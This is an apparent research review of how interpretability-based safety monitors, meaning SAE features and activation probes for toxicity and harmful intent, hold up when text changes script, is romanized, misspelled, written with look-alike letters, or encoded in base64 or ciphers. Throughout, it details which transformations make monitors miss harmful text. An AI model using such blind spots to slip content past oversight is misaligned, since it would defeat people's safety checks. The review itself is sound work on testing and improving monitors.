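Unlike translation, converting Serbian between its Cyrillic and Latin alphabets changes only the letters. Every Cyrillic letter has a fixed Latin equivalent, so a simple program can do the conversion. Belgrade is written "Београд" in Cyrillic and "Beograd" in Latin letters, and both are pronounced the same. A language model still receives them as different tokens, because computers store Cyrillic and Latin letters separately, even those that look identical.

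Serbs routinely use both alphabets, according to *Choosing between Cyrillic and Latin for linguistic citizenship in contemporary Serbia*, but some people connect Cyrillic with national loyalty or nationalism, and Latin with a Western outlook. These associations hardly matter in a sentence about a bridge, but a reader might find a hostile comment about an ethnic group slightly more threatening in one alphabet than in the other, so its meaning would not stay exactly the same.

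### How many features stay active?

Karne prepared 300 sentences, each in four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters. Each version had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence for comparison, which made 3,600 texts. Karne ran them through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token in each of the model's 62 layers.

The table shows the Jaccard overlap between pairs of texts, averaged over all layers. The last column gives the equivalent number of shared features, assuming each text activates 22.

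| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | about 19 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 | about 17 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | about 15 |
| Alphabet, wording and language | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | about 12 |
| All of these and the meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | about 5 |

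An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share about seven more features than unrelated sentences do, although they have only their meaning in common. The overlap reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, where the effect was strongest. Some features therefore respond to something close to meaning, and changing the alphabet disrupts features less than the other changes tested.

The table compares alphabets in Serbian but wordings in English. A smaller study, *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), made both comparisons in Serbian, using 30 sentences and five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The same sentence in the two alphabets had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.54 for a paraphrase in the same alphabet.

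Model size made a large difference in that study. In the smallest model, the overlap was 0.50 for the same sentence in both alphabets and about 0.42 for unrelated sentences, so most of the shared features had nothing to do with the content. In the largest model, the overlaps were 0.65 and 0.21.

Both studies measure features only at the last token, which in a complete sentence is usually a full stop. That token is the same in both alphabets, and the model has already processed the rest of the sentence by then. The overlap could be lower at the words themselves, where the tokens differ.

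### What a feature's label leaves out

The feature a monitor relies on may switch off even when most others stay on, so Karne tested individual features using their labels on Neuronpedia. A language model writes each label, a short description such as "political leaders", after reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Going by its label, a feature should fire on that subject in any language or alphabet.

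Karne chose features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, then discarded those whose labels described spelling, formatting or a particular language. The remaining features had fired despite a change of alphabet, wording and language, so they were good candidates for tracking meaning. The table shows how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

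| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 16, features missed Serbian sentences about as often in Cyrillic as in Latin letters. By layer 53, they missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin letters (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Between those layers, the miss rate for English paraphrases halved.

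The gap between English and Serbian is probably overstated, because Karne chose features that fired on English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets is fairer, because Karne used neither version to choose the features.

The layer 53 figures also give a minimum for the effect of the alphabet alone. Features fired on 74.4% of the Latin versions and 65.4% of the Cyrillic ones. So in at least 9% of all cases, a feature fired on the Latin version but not on the Cyrillic one. That is 12% of the cases in which it fired on the Latin version. The true share is higher because some features fired only on the Cyrillic version. One labelled "diseases and conditions" fired on a sentence about infectious diseases in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic, but not in Serbian Latin.

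Smaller models did worse. In the last layer that Karne tested in Gemma-3-1B, features missed 49.4% of the Latin versions and 58.2% of the Cyrillic ones.

A feature's label would not reveal such a gap. Suppose Karne's hypothetical "violent content" feature fires on 93% of violent passages in English and 65% in Serbian Cyrillic. The passages that activate it most strongly would all be violent, so the label would describe them accurately. The label's author would never see the 35% of violent Serbian passages that the feature missed. Someone choosing features for a monitor could check the label against the examples and find nothing wrong.

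Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that some labels were also poor descriptions. A feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. The label hardly fits the sentence, but whatever the feature detected was still present in the Cyrillic version, so a bad label cannot explain why the feature missed only that version. With labels from a second language model, the ratio between the alphabets at layer 53 was almost the same, at 1.36.

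When a feature fails to fire, the model may still have kept the meaning. Karne points out that a related, more general feature may fire instead, but a monitor that watches only the original feature would miss the text.

### Does the gap come from training data?

The miss rates track the amount of text on the web in each language and script. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of the pages in recent versions of Common Crawl, a large public web archive. Russian accounts for 6% to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Karne also cites a 2016 estimate that about 70% of Serbian text is in Latin letters. If that ratio holds in the archive, Serbian Cyrillic makes up less than 0.1% of its pages.

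Other evidence also suggests that Latin letters dominate online. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, quotes a Belgrade student who writes her notes in Cyrillic but finds Latin easier on a computer. Internet Society NGO (2026) reported that Serbia had 157,783 web domains under its Latin-letter ending and 3,189 under its Cyrillic one at the end of 2025. Domain names are only a rough guide, because a site with a Latin address can publish in Cyrillic. In the earlier Serbian study, Karne assumed that people use the two alphabets about equally.

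Cyrillic letters alone do not seem to stop features from firing. Russian is also written in Cyrillic, and features missed far fewer sentences in Russian than in Serbian written in either alphabet, although the selection method favoured Russian. The extra tokens Serbian needs in Cyrillic are not a convincing explanation either, because differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the Latin and Cyrillic versions.

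Training data is therefore a plausible cause, but the evidence is only that the order matches across four kinds of text. The figures also describe the web rather than the data Google used to train Gemma. It is unclear why the gap grows with depth. Karne suggests that later layers specialise in the forms of text most common in the model's training data, but does not test this.

### Why did romanization seem to change almost everything?

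*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers romanized sentences in languages such as Hindi, Russian and Japanese, rewriting them in Latin letters. They then compared "language-associated units", which are neurons or SAE features that fire mainly on one language or a few. The overlap between the units for native-script and romanized text was typically below 0.3. Romanized text also shared almost no such units with English, so the model was not simply processing it as English.

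The method of choosing these units explains much of the contrast with Serbian. For each unit, Verma and colleagues measured the share of tokens in each language on which it fires. They scaled these shares to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the scaled share for language k. A unit that fires only on Hindi has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally often in all 11 languages has an entropy of log 11, or about 2.4. Verma and colleagues kept the units with low entropy, so their method would leave out a feature that responded to diseases equally in every language.

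SAE features also had to be active in at least 98% of the examples in some language. No feature for a particular topic, such as toxicity, could pass that test, because most sentences are about something else. The method finds features that indicate which language or script the text is in, so it is not surprising that many of them change when the script does.

An experiment in Llama-3.2-1B also supports this reading. Verma and colleagues set the activity of the Hindi neurons that their method had selected only for native script to its average on English text. The model then often switched from Hindi to fluent English. Doing the same to neurons selected for both native and romanized Hindi only slightly affected how well the model predicted Hindi text. The script-specific neurons therefore seem to help determine which language the model writes in.

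The Serbian studies counted every feature active at the last token, including those for content. The two sets of results could both be right if a change of script replaces most of the features that mark the script but leaves most of the others active.

### Is romanized text too rare to be a fair test?

Karne reconciles the results differently, suggesting that models rarely see romanized text in training, so romanizing a sentence makes it unusual as well as changing its letters. Serbian is naturally written in both alphabets, so converting from one to the other avoids this problem.

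Romanized text is fairly common among people who use these languages. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a sample of WhatsApp messages to a maternal health organisation in India, in which more than 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. Private messages may seldom reach a model's training data, though, and they differ from the text that Verma and colleagues tested. People shorten words and improvise spellings, as in "krna chaiye" for "should do", whereas Verma and colleagues used a program that follows fixed rules. Text romanized by such a program could be rare even if romanized Hindi is common.

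Verma and colleagues reject a lack of training data as the explanation, because larger models can translate romanized text. They scored translations into English by how closely their meaning matched a reference translation. Llama-3-8B scored 0.67 on romanized Russian, not far below its 0.75 on Russian in Cyrillic, yet the average overlap in units across languages was only about 0.25. The argument does not hold for Hindi, where romanization lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.42, or for Japanese, where the score fell from 0.67 to 0.14. Even for Russian, a good translation does not show that the model saw much romanized text in training, since the model may be able to work out unfamiliar spellings.

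Stronger evidence against the rarity explanation comes from an experiment that moved activations from one prompt to another. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) gave a model a prompt to translate one word, such as "elephant", and saved the activations at that word's last token. They then inserted these activations into a prompt to translate another word, such as "sun". If the activations contained the meaning "elephant", the model should give the word for elephant instead of the word for sun.

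Saji and colleagues did this with source words in native script and again with the same words romanized. The probability that the model output the transplanted word followed almost the same curve across layers in both cases, with a KL divergence below 0.01 (0 means identical). The main test used Gemma-2-9B and Indian languages. At least for simple words, a model can represent the meaning of romanized text in a form that works much like the one for native script.

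Differences between models also explain part of the contrast. When Karne repeated the Serbian test in Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between alphabets fell from 0.73 to 0.48, closer to the 0.25 that Verma and colleagues found in a similar Llama model.

Rarity may still contribute, but the researchers' different choices of features are the better-supported explanation. Applying each method to the other language would help separate the two explanations. If rarity is the main cause, counting all active features should show low overlap for romanized Russian, while language-associated units should be largely the same for the two Serbian alphabets. If the choice of features is the main cause, the results should be reversed.

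### What carries over to toxicity features?

All of these studies used ordinary text, so their percentages do not predict how often a toxicity feature would fail. The general warning about labels still applies, since a feature labelled "insults" on the basis of English examples may work less well in Serbian, and less well in one Serbian alphabet than the other, particularly in a late layer. But a new alphabet does not necessarily disable a toxicity detector. In the experiment by Gallifant and colleagues, a detector trained on English comments did better on Russian than on German.

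Toxic comments could be harder than Karne's sentences, because a toxicity feature may fire at the swear word rather than at the full stop. People who write Serbian in Latin letters online also often leave out the accents, so the text no longer corresponds exactly to Cyrillic. When Verma and colleagues removed the accents from romanized text, they again found largely different language-associated units.

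Romanizing a message can change a model's behaviour even when the model understands the subject. Khullar and colleagues asked models to sort health messages by urgency. One model described a romanized question about the eighth month of pregnancy as a general inquiry but put it in the category for messages with too little information. It correctly classified similar questions in English and native-script Marathi. In a controlled test with the same content in both scripts, romanization lowered the average F1 by 5.4 points. The task did not involve toxicity, but it shows why a comprehension check and a detection test can give different results.

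A toxicity feature that still fires after a change of alphabet could be tied to particular words, because a model that has learned both spellings of an insult could use one feature for that word. Passing this test rules out dependence on particular letters or tokens, but not on a list of words.

The missing experiment would be inexpensive. Researchers could collect toxic and clean Serbian comments, convert each from Cyrillic to Latin or the reverse, and count how often a toxicity feature fires on each version. They would not need translators or new toxicity ratings, although Serbian speakers should check whether the choice of alphabet changes the tone.

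### Look-alike letters

Some Latin and Cyrillic letters look the same, so a writer can replace a few letters in an English word without any visible change. The replacements can stand for different sounds, as with the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "P" but stands for an "R" sound. This differs from converting Serbian between alphabets, which preserves the sounds and rewrites the whole text in an established spelling. A word that mixes alphabets is not a normal spelling in any language, and a model has probably seen few examples of it.

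The Serbian results show that a model can connect two spellings when both are common in ordinary writing. They are weak evidence that a toxicity feature would fire on a word that mixes alphabets by using look-alike letters, because such a word is more like a misspelling. Whether the feature fires would probably depend on whether the model has rebuilt the intended word by the feature's layer. None of the Serbian or romanization studies tested this.

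## What happens when the text is encoded?

Detectors of harmful text mostly fail on encoded text that the model cannot read, but they can work again once the model has learned the code. Encoding is therefore the hardest test of whether a feature depends on familiar words, though it is informative only if the model can decode the text. Most of the available evidence is about harmful requests, and nobody appears to have published a test of toxicity features on encoded insults.

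### Why encoding is the hardest test

A misspelled insult usually keeps fragments of the original word, and a translated one uses words the model may have seen in ordinary writing. An encoded insult has neither, so a feature can respond to its meaning only if the model decodes it internally.

Base64 is a standard encoding that programmers use to send files through systems built for plain text. It regroups the bits that store a text into sets of six and writes each set as one of 64 characters. Three English letters become four characters, so the characters don't line up with the letters. The same word can be encoded in at least three ways, depending on where it starts in the text. So a model can't just learn one new spelling for each swear word, as it might with a common misspelling.

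Strong models can decode base64. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), three current models each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages. Less common codes are harder to decode because models rarely see them in training.

### An early test with translations and base64

An early result on encoded text comes from *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, published in 2024 by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons, some using raw activations from the middle layer and others using SAE features. They then tested the classifiers on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64. On this set, the classifier based on SAE features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one based on raw activations. The gap was smaller on the original prompts.

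In another example, which tested misspelling, someone who described themselves as a biology student asked about the long-term complications of pneumonia, once in standard English and once in heavily abbreviated spelling. The question was harmless, but the classifier based on raw activations labeled one version harmful. The classifier based on features labeled both harmless. A single example cannot show how often either classifier makes such mistakes.

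Bricken and colleagues saw these results as evidence that features may generalise better to other languages and encodings. But they asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. They also called raw activations a strong baseline, since these did slightly better than features on prompts written by people. The SAE behind the 0.96 result may have had an advantage because its training data was mostly about biology.

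The score says little about base64 in particular, because it combines languages and encodings. An invented example shows how much a combined score can hide. Suppose a classifier ranks every translated prompt correctly but cannot read base64, so it gives all the base64 prompts the same middling score. Those prompts then rank below the harmful translations and above the harmless ones, which counts as correct in both cases. The classifier is reduced to guessing only when it compares two base64 prompts. If a share p of both the harmful and the harmless prompts is in base64, then

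AUROC = 1 − p²/2

If a quarter of the prompts were in base64, the AUROC would be 0.97, even though the classifier had learned nothing about their content. Separate scores for each language and encoding would show whether this happened.

The classifier also used cues other than harm. One important feature responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics, which the classifier treated as a sign that a prompt was harmless. This feature was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three of the test sets, including the translated and encoded one, and most of that activity was on harmless prompts. It may have contributed to the 0.96, since a formatting feature can still work after a prompt is translated, even though it is unrelated to bioweapons.

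### Later comparisons of SAE features and ordinary probes

Researchers at several organisations have since compared SAE-based probes with ordinary ones, and in most of their results the ordinary probes did better when the test data differed from the training data. None of the researchers reported a separate score for encoded text, so their results are mainly evidence about the broader claim that SAE features generalise better.

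In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma-2-9B and tested them on eight datasets that differed from the training data, including three in which they had changed the language. Ordinary linear probes generally did better than SAE probes.

A feature can be tied to particular words. For example, one that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues then tested the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active in English and did not fire at all on the French phrase. Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain this, because Gemma-2-9B almost certainly understands the French for "living room".

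Kantamneni and colleagues also suggest that the advantage Bricken and colleagues found may have come from a weak baseline. Bricken's team took each SAE feature's maximum over all tokens, and did the same for each number in the raw activations. A feature's maximum shows how strongly it fired at its peak in the prompt. But a single number in a raw activation usually has no clear meaning, and taking each number's maximum separately produces a vector that may not resemble the activation at any token.

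To test this explanation, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods on randomly selected datasets from their collection. SAE probes that used the maximum beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of them. When they added an ordinary probe that learned how much weight to give each token, the SAE probes won on only 8.7%.

A study at OpenAI dealt with something closer to toxic language. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained probes on activations from a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment and violence in passages that experts had labelled. With enough training data, SAE probes that used each feature's maximum activation did better than ordinary last-token probes on data like the training set. But SAE probes trained on English passages generalised worse to other languages than the ordinary probes did.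 A third method carried over relatively well. The researchers asked the model whether the passage contained harassment or violence, then applied a linear probe to the activation at the end of the question.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results for harmful intent. They tested probes on new datasets and new kinds of jailbreak. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999. Probes that used about 20 SAE features fitted the training data well but did noticeably worse on the new data.

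Smith and colleagues also tested whether the SAE had discarded useful information, by training an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations. Its AUROC was only about 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations when tested on familiar data, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new data. This fits Ma and colleagues' prediction that an SAE keeps stable cues and loses some of the more varied evidence. The comparison may even have favored the ordinary probe, because Smith and colleagues had used SAE features to find misleading formatting cues and remove them from the data.

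Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments test whether a classifier benefits from relying on only a few concepts, which is not really a test of SAEs, since even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that SAEs should help with important tasks such as detecting harmful intent, and that a large gap suggests they have failed to find the right concepts. Under either view, a monitor built from a few SAE features may miss harmful text that the model's activations still reveal.

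### What happens when a model learns a code

The clearest evidence about encoding comes from an experiment that changed the model's ability to read the text but left the detectors unchanged. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect harmful intent involving biological weapons, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B as it processed ordinary text. It then tested the probes on prompts written in five character-level ciphers that are rare in training data and that the model could not read.

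On encoded text, four kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.67, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. He and colleagues then trained a separate version of the model on each cipher, using encoded chatbot conversations and explanations of the code. They did not retrain the probes, but AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. In the main comparison, their own probe scored up to 0.9885, close to its 0.999 on plain text.

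The encoded prompts and the probes were the same before and after this training, so the improvement is best explained by the model having learned to recover the prompts' meaning. The result also shows that the decoded meaning appeared in a form that a probe trained on plain text could detect. The probes had failed earlier because the model could not decode the cipher, although the first set of scores alone could have suggested that the probes depended on ordinary spelling.

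The experiment doesn't show that the probes stopped relying on words. A model that decodes a cipher may rebuild the original words internally, as it does with misspelled ones, and a probe could respond to the rebuilt name of a dangerous pathogen. He et al. found that all their probes did worse on harmless plain-text prompts that mentioned such names, for example in crossword clues. They reported only AUROC for the cipher test, so it is unclear how many harmful prompts the probes would have caught at a 1% false positive rate.

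### Why probes can score above chance on unread text

A probe can do better than guessing by picking up on a text's length, so the scores of 0.57 to 0.67 don't necessarily show that the model partly understood the ciphers. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, examined this problem in two guard models, which are separate models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained a linear probe on plain prompts and applied it to the same prompts in 19 altered forms, from light character changes to full ciphers.

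Before Zhang and colleagues controlled for prompt length, the probe seemed to detect harmful content in 17 of the 19 forms for one guard and 12 for the other. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, and encoding preserved the difference. With length controlled, only six forms passed for the first guard and seven for the second. The researchers then also required the probe to do clearly better than it did on forms that the guard's underlying model could never decode, which left four forms for each guard.

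They also found that the probe could recognise an encoded prompt because its training data included the plain version. Another result disappeared when they tested the probe on prompts that were not in its training data in any form. These checks also ruled out the most striking early finding, that one guard represented the content of a cipher without blocking any of the prompts. The guard's underlying model could not decode that cipher at all.

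The forms that passed the checks changed the text only lightly. Zhang and colleagues describe the guards' understanding of real ciphers as unmeasured. A low score from a linear probe does not prove that the content is absent, because the probe could miss content that the model represents in a more complicated way.

### Fewer harmful answers, but less understanding

Results based only on a model's answers can mislead for a similar reason. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, published in October 2026, reports 10,500 responses from five small open-weight models. The researcher wrote 300 harmful requests with the help of a language model and converted each into six other forms. Automated rules and a language model sorted each response by whether it gave harmful help, handled the request safely or misunderstood it. The study did not examine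 the models' features.

| Form of the request | Harmful help | Safe response | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Leetspeak with emojis | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

The models gave far fewer harmful answers when requests were in leetspeak or base64, but mostly because they misunderstood the requests. The models gave harmful help in response to 343 plain requests. When the same models received those requests in base64, they misunderstood 299, handled only 34 safely, and gave responses too unclear to classify to the other ten.

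The models differed greatly in how well they read base64. Gemma 2 9B misunderstood 16% of the encoded requests and Llama 3.1 8B misunderstood 27%. The other three models each misunderstood more than 90%. Size alone does not explain this, because Mistral 7B misunderstood 97% despite being nearly as large as Llama 3.1 8B.

Some models wrote that they had decoded a request and then answered a different one. When asked about attacking a database, for example, Mistral 7B gave a recipe for tomato sauce. A comprehension check therefore has to compare the model's interpretation with the original text, not just ask whether the model has understood.

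The failure rates are approximate. A human reviewer checked 29 responses to heavily altered prompts that the automated judge had labelled as misunderstandings, and agreed with 19 of the labels. Six of the other ten were safe responses, so the rates may be too high. But short refusals counted as safe, even though a model can refuse a strange-looking message without understanding it. The study had no harmless requests for comparison, and the models ran in a compressed form that may have made them worse at decoding.

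### When is a silent feature informative?

Silence on text that the model has not understood is no evidence that a feature is word-bound, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the model understands a share c of the encoded texts, and the feature misses a share m of those. If the feature never fires on text that the model has not understood, then

overall miss rate = (1 − c) + c·m

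If encoded insults were as hard to read as the encoded requests, c would be about 3% in Mistral 7B and about 84% in Gemma 2 9B. The overall miss rate in Mistral would then be at least 97%, even for a feature that fired on every insult the model understood. In Gemma, it could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. If a feature failed to fire on nearly all encoded insults, we would therefore learn very little about it in Mistral, but much more in Gemma.

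Even a correct answer is imperfect evidence of understanding, because the model may have decoded the text only as it wrote. Measuring the feature again once the decoded words appear in the answer would not solve the problem, because the model would then be reading plain text. In a stricter test, researchers could require an immediate one-word answer that depends on the meaning, so the model couldn't write out a translation first. A correct answer would then show that the model had recovered at least some of the meaning by the time it began to answer.

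Researchers could adapt the experiment by He and colleagues to test a toxicity feature. They would measure the feature's activation on encoded insults before and after teaching the model the code, with encoded harmless comments as a control. Because the extra training might disrupt the feature, they would also need to check that it still activated on unencoded insults. If it did, but did not activate on encoded insults that the model could now decode, that would be good evidence that the feature depended on the original wording.

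## If a feature survives these changes, does it track harm?

A feature that keeps firing on misspelled, translated and encoded insults does not depend on one spelling, but it may still not track harm. These changes preserve other properties of the text, such as its topic, its tone or the form of a request, and the feature could be responding to any of them. For example, Bricken and colleagues' bioweapons classifier had a formatting feature, and a formatting instruction such as a word limit remains when a request is translated into Korean. Surviving these changes is necessary for a feature that tracks harm, provided the model understands the new version, but it is not sufficient. Researchers also need to remove the harm from the text and check that the feature stops firing.

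### Harmless prompts in the form of harmful ones

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect malicious requests. Each probe used the last layer's activation at a prompt's last token to distinguish one set of malicious requests from one set of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets.

The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the malicious prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The correct answer for every rewritten prompt was "harmless", so every error was a false alarm. The table gives the range over four sets of malicious prompts. Alpaca and Dolly are the two sets of ordinary instructions.

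| Model | Ordinary instructions | Fall in accuracy (points) | Harmless rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Alpaca | 74–91 | 76–92% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Dolly | 63–81 | 63–82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 78–90 | 79–91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 74–86 | 75–87% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Alpaca | 63–90 | 64–91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Dolly | 68–82 | 68–84% |

For Gemma with Alpaca, the probe's accuracy on one set fell from 99.0% to 24.4% because its output changed too little when the harm was removed. It flagged nearly all the malicious prompts and still flagged about 76% of the harmless rewrites.

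### Instruction patterns and trigger words

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on two shortcuts. One is the instruction pattern, meaning how a request is phrased and structured, and the other is trigger words, which are common in malicious requests. Different experiments support each shortcut.

The probes still flagged the harmless rewrites as harmful even though the dangerous words were gone, which is evidence that the probes respond to instruction patterns. In a follow-up, GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the original phrasing. The probes then correctly classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless.

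This recovery has other possible explanations. Some of the rewrites were probably strange English, since the instructions to GPT-4o suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes", whereas the paraphrases had to read naturally. The probes may therefore have been reacting partly to odd wording. Wang and colleagues also report no results for paraphrased malicious prompts. A probe that flags only prompts phrased like its training examples would flag almost no harmless paraphrases, but it would also miss harmful ones. Their results on unfamiliar data suggest that this is a real possibility, since probes trained on other malicious prompts caught at most 43% of one new set of harmful requests and 31% of another.

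The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the questions in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. This is evidence that the probes respond to trigger words. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original test, usually above 95%, so a high score on that test requires little more than vocabulary. This doesn't show that the probes used the same words as the classifier.

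Other classifiers did no better on the harmless rewrites, and reading an earlier layer did not solve the problem on unfamiliar data. But when Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were malicious, the models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in every set correctly. The models could therefore tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, even though the probes did not detect this distinction at the end of the prompt.

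One remedy, which Tillman and Mossing also used, is to ask the model to classify the text before reading its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), adding a 29-token classification instruction after the user's message consistently improved the detection of malicious prompts on unfamiliar benchmarks. Even placeholder categories improved the ranking of prompts, and naming the real categories also improved detection at low false positive rates in some models.

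### A feature for slang in several languages

Tone can also survive translation. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) searched the chat version of Gemma-2-9B for SAE features that respond to slang. They used words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" and "sick", so a feature could not separate the two uses by spelling alone. Their 8,621 examples were in English, Hebrew and Russian.

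Kialy and colleagues ranked features by the difference in firing rates, as *Qwen-Scope* did, but compared slang with literal uses of words instead of toxic with clean comments. At layer 20, ten features ranked in the top 100 in all three languages. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, at most seven did. The table shows how often two of the ten features fired on the tokens of the chosen words.

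| Language | Feature 35440, slang | Feature 35440, literal | Feature 93521, slang | Feature 93521, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.9% | 7.8% | 40.7% | 1.0% |
| Hebrew | 24.0% | 2.8% | 13.4% | 0.3% |
| Russian | 28.8% | 1.3% | 43.0% | 1.0% |

The features fired less often in Hebrew, but in every language they were strongly selective for slang. Amplifying the ten features together also made the model's writing less formal in all three languages and in six others that Kialy and colleagues had not used to find them, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic.

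These features therefore carry over between languages and alphabets, but they respond to slang, which is often friendly. One example uses "sick" to praise a car. The slang and literal uses also differ in emotion and subject, so Kialy and colleagues don't claim that the features respond only to informality.

### How a tone feature could pass for a toxicity feature

Kialy and colleagues suggest that taboo language may activate some of the same features, though they did not test toxic text. About half of the shared features promote informal words, including some profanity. If toxic comments are usually more informal than clean ones, a search for toxicity features could easily find a feature that tracks tone.

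Suppose a feature fires on 60% of informal comments and 8% of formal ones, whatever they say. Suppose also that 80% of toxic comments are informal, compared with 20% of clean ones. Then

P(fires | toxic) = 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.496

P(fires | clean) = 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.184

The feature fires 2.7 times as often on toxic comments, although it does not respond to toxicity at all. In general, the gap between the two rates is

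Δ = (a − b)(q_toxic − q_clean)

where a and b are the feature's firing rates on informal and formal text, and q_toxic and q_clean are the shares of toxic and clean comments that are informal. Here the gap is 0.52 × 0.6, or about 0.31. The method in *Qwen-Scope* does not require anyone to interpret a feature before using it as a detector, so nobody would necessarily notice.

Now suppose researchers respell the toxic comments in leetspeak, and the feature responds to the new spelling because it is informal. The feature fires on 60% of these comments, so its miss rate falls from about 50% to 40%. But it would also fire on 60% of the clean comments if they were respelled, so it can't distinguish toxic comments from clean ones in leetspeak. Researchers who respell only the toxic comments could wrongly conclude that the feature survives respelling and even improves.

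That control would not work as well for translation. If the translator preserves the tone, most toxic comments are still informal and most clean ones are still formal, so the gap of 0.31 could remain. Researchers would need toxic and clean comments with the same tone to show that the feature tracks tone rather than harm.

### Keeping the words and removing the harm

The complementary test varies the words and the harm separately. A feature that tracks harm should stop firing when researchers keep the words but remove the harm, for example by using a complaint that quotes an insult, a lesson on the history of a slur, or a medical question containing a word that is often obscene. It should continue to fire when they keep the harm but remove the usual words.

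Much of the material needed to test this already exists for hate speech. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) counts 1,446 pairs of HateCheck sentences in which an edit leaves the correct label unchanged and 600 in which it reverses the label. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) provides similar tests for Southeast Asian languages, including sentences that quote hate speech, harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, and disguised spellings in Mandarin and Singlish.

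A language model can recognise respelled hate and still mistake harmless sentences for hate. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 misclassified only 5.9% of hateful sentences in leetspeak. But it wrongly labelled as hateful 93.75% of sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, and 70.7% of those with reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves. These results are for the model's answers, and its internal features might behave differently.

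Reclaimed slurs are a less reliable test than quotations. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) points out that whether a use is reclaimed often depends on who is speaking. This may not be clear from the text. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared moderation systems with the judgements of annotators from the affected communities. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. A feature might make the same mistake because the model had no information about the speaker, whereas the text around a quotation usually shows that the writer is condemning the insult.

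### Same topic, different request

The closest published test on activations concerns harmful requests. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes in five models on ordinary sets of harmful and harmless prompts. He then tested them on pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form, where only one request in each pair was harmful. For example, one might be for help spreading malicious software and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models wrote candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand. The table shows the probes' AUROC on the ordinary test and on the main set of 70 pairs.

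| Detector | Ordinary test | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes in five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Two text classifiers based on words or character sequences | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |

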